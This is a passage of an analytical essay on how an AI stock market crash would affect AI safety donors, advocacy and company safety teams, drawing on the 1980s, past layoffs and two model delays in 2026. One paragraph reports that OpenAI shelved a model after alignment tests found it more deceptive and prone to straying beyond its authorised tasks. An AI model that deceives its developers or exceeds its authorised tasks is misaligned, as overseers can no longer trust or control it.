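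Donors could sell their AI shares. Greg Colbourn, replying to Todd, compared safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies, and said the shares gave them a reason to oppose stopping AI development. Todd took the point seriously but thought selling would cost too much. If AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market to 50 percent, their shares would do about ten times as well as the market. A donor who had sold them for an index fund would then have about a tenth as much money as one who had kept them, when AI was most powerful and safety work most urgent.

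This approach, called mission hedging, means owning whatever does well when the problem gets worse. Another reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested that people who are very pessimistic about AI should instead own investments that gain when AI shares crash, so that they would have money to spend during the extra time a crash would give them. The better choice depends on whether a donor expects money to achieve more in a fast-moving boom or in the quieter years after one.

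Moskovitz's public statements are slight evidence against Colbourn's worry about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing", but he had already given up his personal profit from the shares.

### Would a crash discredit the warnings?

Todd also feared that a crash would make safety advocates look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that politicians would lose interest for some years. Todd didn't think this reaction would be rational. A halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to Todd's forecast for transformative AI, but would barely change how much Todd thinks the world should spend on safety.

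Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, explains why the damage could be severe. Specialists in AI policy earned their influence by being right that AI would advance faster than politicians expected. They often cited investment figures to show AI's importance, so opponents could use a crash as evidence that they had exaggerated. Safety policy also has few natural allies in Washington, because the right dislikes regulation and much of the left doubts that AI is advancing so quickly. Meanwhile, the leading companies would carry on, since they had already arranged most of their computing power for the next few years. Dangerous systems would still be on the way, and fewer people would be willing to listen to warnings about them.

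Leicht advises saying little after a crash and returning when the debate revives. Reminding politicians of the caveats in old predictions would only draw attention to the parts that turned out wrong. Todd's advice for the period before a crash is more useful. It is to be careful about promoting short-term AI progress, because doing so makes the case for safety seem to depend on that progress.

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) doesn't expect a crash to end effective altruists' funding, but hopes that losses far greater than those at FTX will lead some of them to reconsider their beliefs.

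*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also warns that funders and journalists will lose interest after a crash. But it argues that a bubble would mean more time to prepare, because there would be no bubble if language models were a quick route to human-level AI. This doesn't follow. As the essay itself notes elsewhere, companies could transform the economy and still lose their investment to cheaper competitors. Its picture of slow, painful technical progress also looks wrong now.

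The effect of a crash on AI safety work would depend more on its cause than its size. If lenders became nervous about debt while the models kept improving, warnings about powerful AI would be as well founded as before, but politicians would be harder to convince. If the models stopped improving, the warnings would look premature and safety researchers would have more time. Senator considers a different scenario, in which the arms race between companies ends in a disaster. He expects the disaster to bring excessive regulation and end funding for research as well as for products. People who had warned about AI might then lose their grants even though they had been right.

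The 1980s offer little evidence about how a downturn would affect AI safety work. The AI label lost its appeal to investors and customers, but CPSR and Parnas hadn't staked their reputations on rapid progress. The fear that a crash would discredit today's safety advocates depends on their having tied their case to it.

### The case for wanting a crash

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against the AI companies, sees a crash as the best opportunity to restrict them. Ellen expects that executives would be distracted and short of money, that journalists would turn on companies they had once praised, and that a public angry about wasted money and other harms would then support restrictions. Ellen would rather act during a crash than wait for an AI disaster, partly because by then the systems might be too powerful and the industry might still find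 backers.

In Ellen's view, safety researchers are badly placed to take advantage of a crash. Many have spent years gaining access to companies and governments, on the assumption that AI would keep advancing. They have few links with other groups that oppose the industry, and little experience of civil disobedience. Ellen wants donors to fund a separate movement and was helping experienced organisers plan one. Seth Herd replied that Ellen's post didn't explain how anyone would use a crash. Karthik Tadepalli thought the US government would rescue AI companies because of competition with China. Ellen disagreed, but would reconsider if, for example, the government put in money on the scale of its $280 billion law to support the chip industry.

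Part of Ellen's case is out of date. It relied on OpenAI and Anthropic each losing more than $5 billion a year, but Anthropic's operations now bring in more cash than they use. Voters also rejected data centres in November 2026 while AI companies were still growing, so public opposition can evidently arise without a crash.

Extra time is the strongest reason for safety researchers to want a slump. One reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected the largest models of 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much computing power as the best ones then in use, and thought a burst bubble might cut that to a third. Growing 300-fold over five years means roughly tripling every year, so losing two thirds would set the companies back by about a year. The delay would be longer if growth had already slowed by then. Todd's guess of a couple of years is less detailed but of the same order.

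More time helps only if enough people use it. Suppose dangerous capabilities are four years away, and safety researchers do 100 units of useful work a year, or 400 in total. If a slump adds one year, they come out ahead only if they still do more than 80 units a year. If it adds two, they need about 67. The 38 percent budget cut in the worked example would leave them with 62 if their output fell in proportion, which is too little in either case. (This treats all years alike. Work done later may be worth more, because researchers can then test the actual systems they are worried about.)

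Safety organisations' output might fall by less than their budgets, because they are now shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and it thinks many employees of AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. A safety organisation with an annual budget of $10 million can employ 20 researchers if each costs $500,000 a year. If its budget fell to $6.2 million but a slump also cut the cost of a researcher to $300,000, it could still employ 20. Pay and computing costs could fall that far after a boom like this one, but only if companies stop competing for the same people.

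The 1980s give this argument some support, since the failure of the start-ups freed some scientists for research. But companies with other sources of profit survive a slump. As one commenter on the bubble essay pointed out, a survivor such as Google could hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their half-finished data centres. Many of those researchers would then go straight back to building more capable models.

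### Safety teams in good years and bad

Companies have cut similar work when money was short. After technology shares fell in 2022, Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, and Twitter's new owner laid off most of the staff who studied the harms of its algorithms. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules on responsible AI. These teams mostly worked on fairness and product design, so people who test models for catastrophic risks might fare differently. Companies now use those tests to decide whether to sell some models, which makes the testers harder to do without.

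The best-known cut to safety work at a leading AI company came during the boom. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "superalignment" team, which was meant to find ways to control systems more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to products. Ellen counts this as evidence that trying to influence the companies from inside is already failing. It shows at least that fast growth didn't protect a safety team that needed the same computers as the rest of the company.

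Outside the companies, recent changes have gone the other way. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Deciding that quickly is useful in a boom, but it gives funders less time to ask how a new organisation would survive a bad year.

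People also worry that a slump would push companies to release models before they are safe. This is plausible because a company short of cash needs new products to sell. But the evidence from the 1980s is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite, as Symbolics shipped unfinished computers while its sales were still growing. Pressure for results later narrowed the research on DARPA's Pilot's Associate program. A safety team under similar pressure might keep its routine tests and drop its more speculative research.

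### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI was losing money heavily when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The decision is some evidence of how the company behaves under financial strain. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

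The decision is weaker evidence about a real slump than it might seem. Businesses don't want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company had a large cash reserve, and the worst of the autumn's share falls came after the decision. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it went only weeks without a new flagship.

Anthropic's delay was more clearly voluntary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. He said Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

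Anthropic went further than investors could have expected from its October filing. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if its models didn't help build their successors. A special class of share leaves the founders largely in control, so they can overrule outside shareholders, and a falling share price alone needn't force them to reverse such a decision.

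But the company made that decision just after raising more than $80 billion in the largest share sale in history, so the decision shows little about what it would do if money were short. Delay gets more expensive when a company has to pay for computers it isn't fully using. Anthropic's ten-year contract with Amazon alone averages about $1.2 billion every six weeks. During a pause in pretraining, Anthropic can use much of that capacity to serve customers and run smaller experiments. In a slump, it would have fewer customers to use the spare computers and less cash to pay for them.

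The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. A slump that set the whole industry back by a year would delay those capabilities roughly 150 times as long. Companies could get some of that time without a crash by agreeing to slow down together, and they would still have the money to pay their safety teams.
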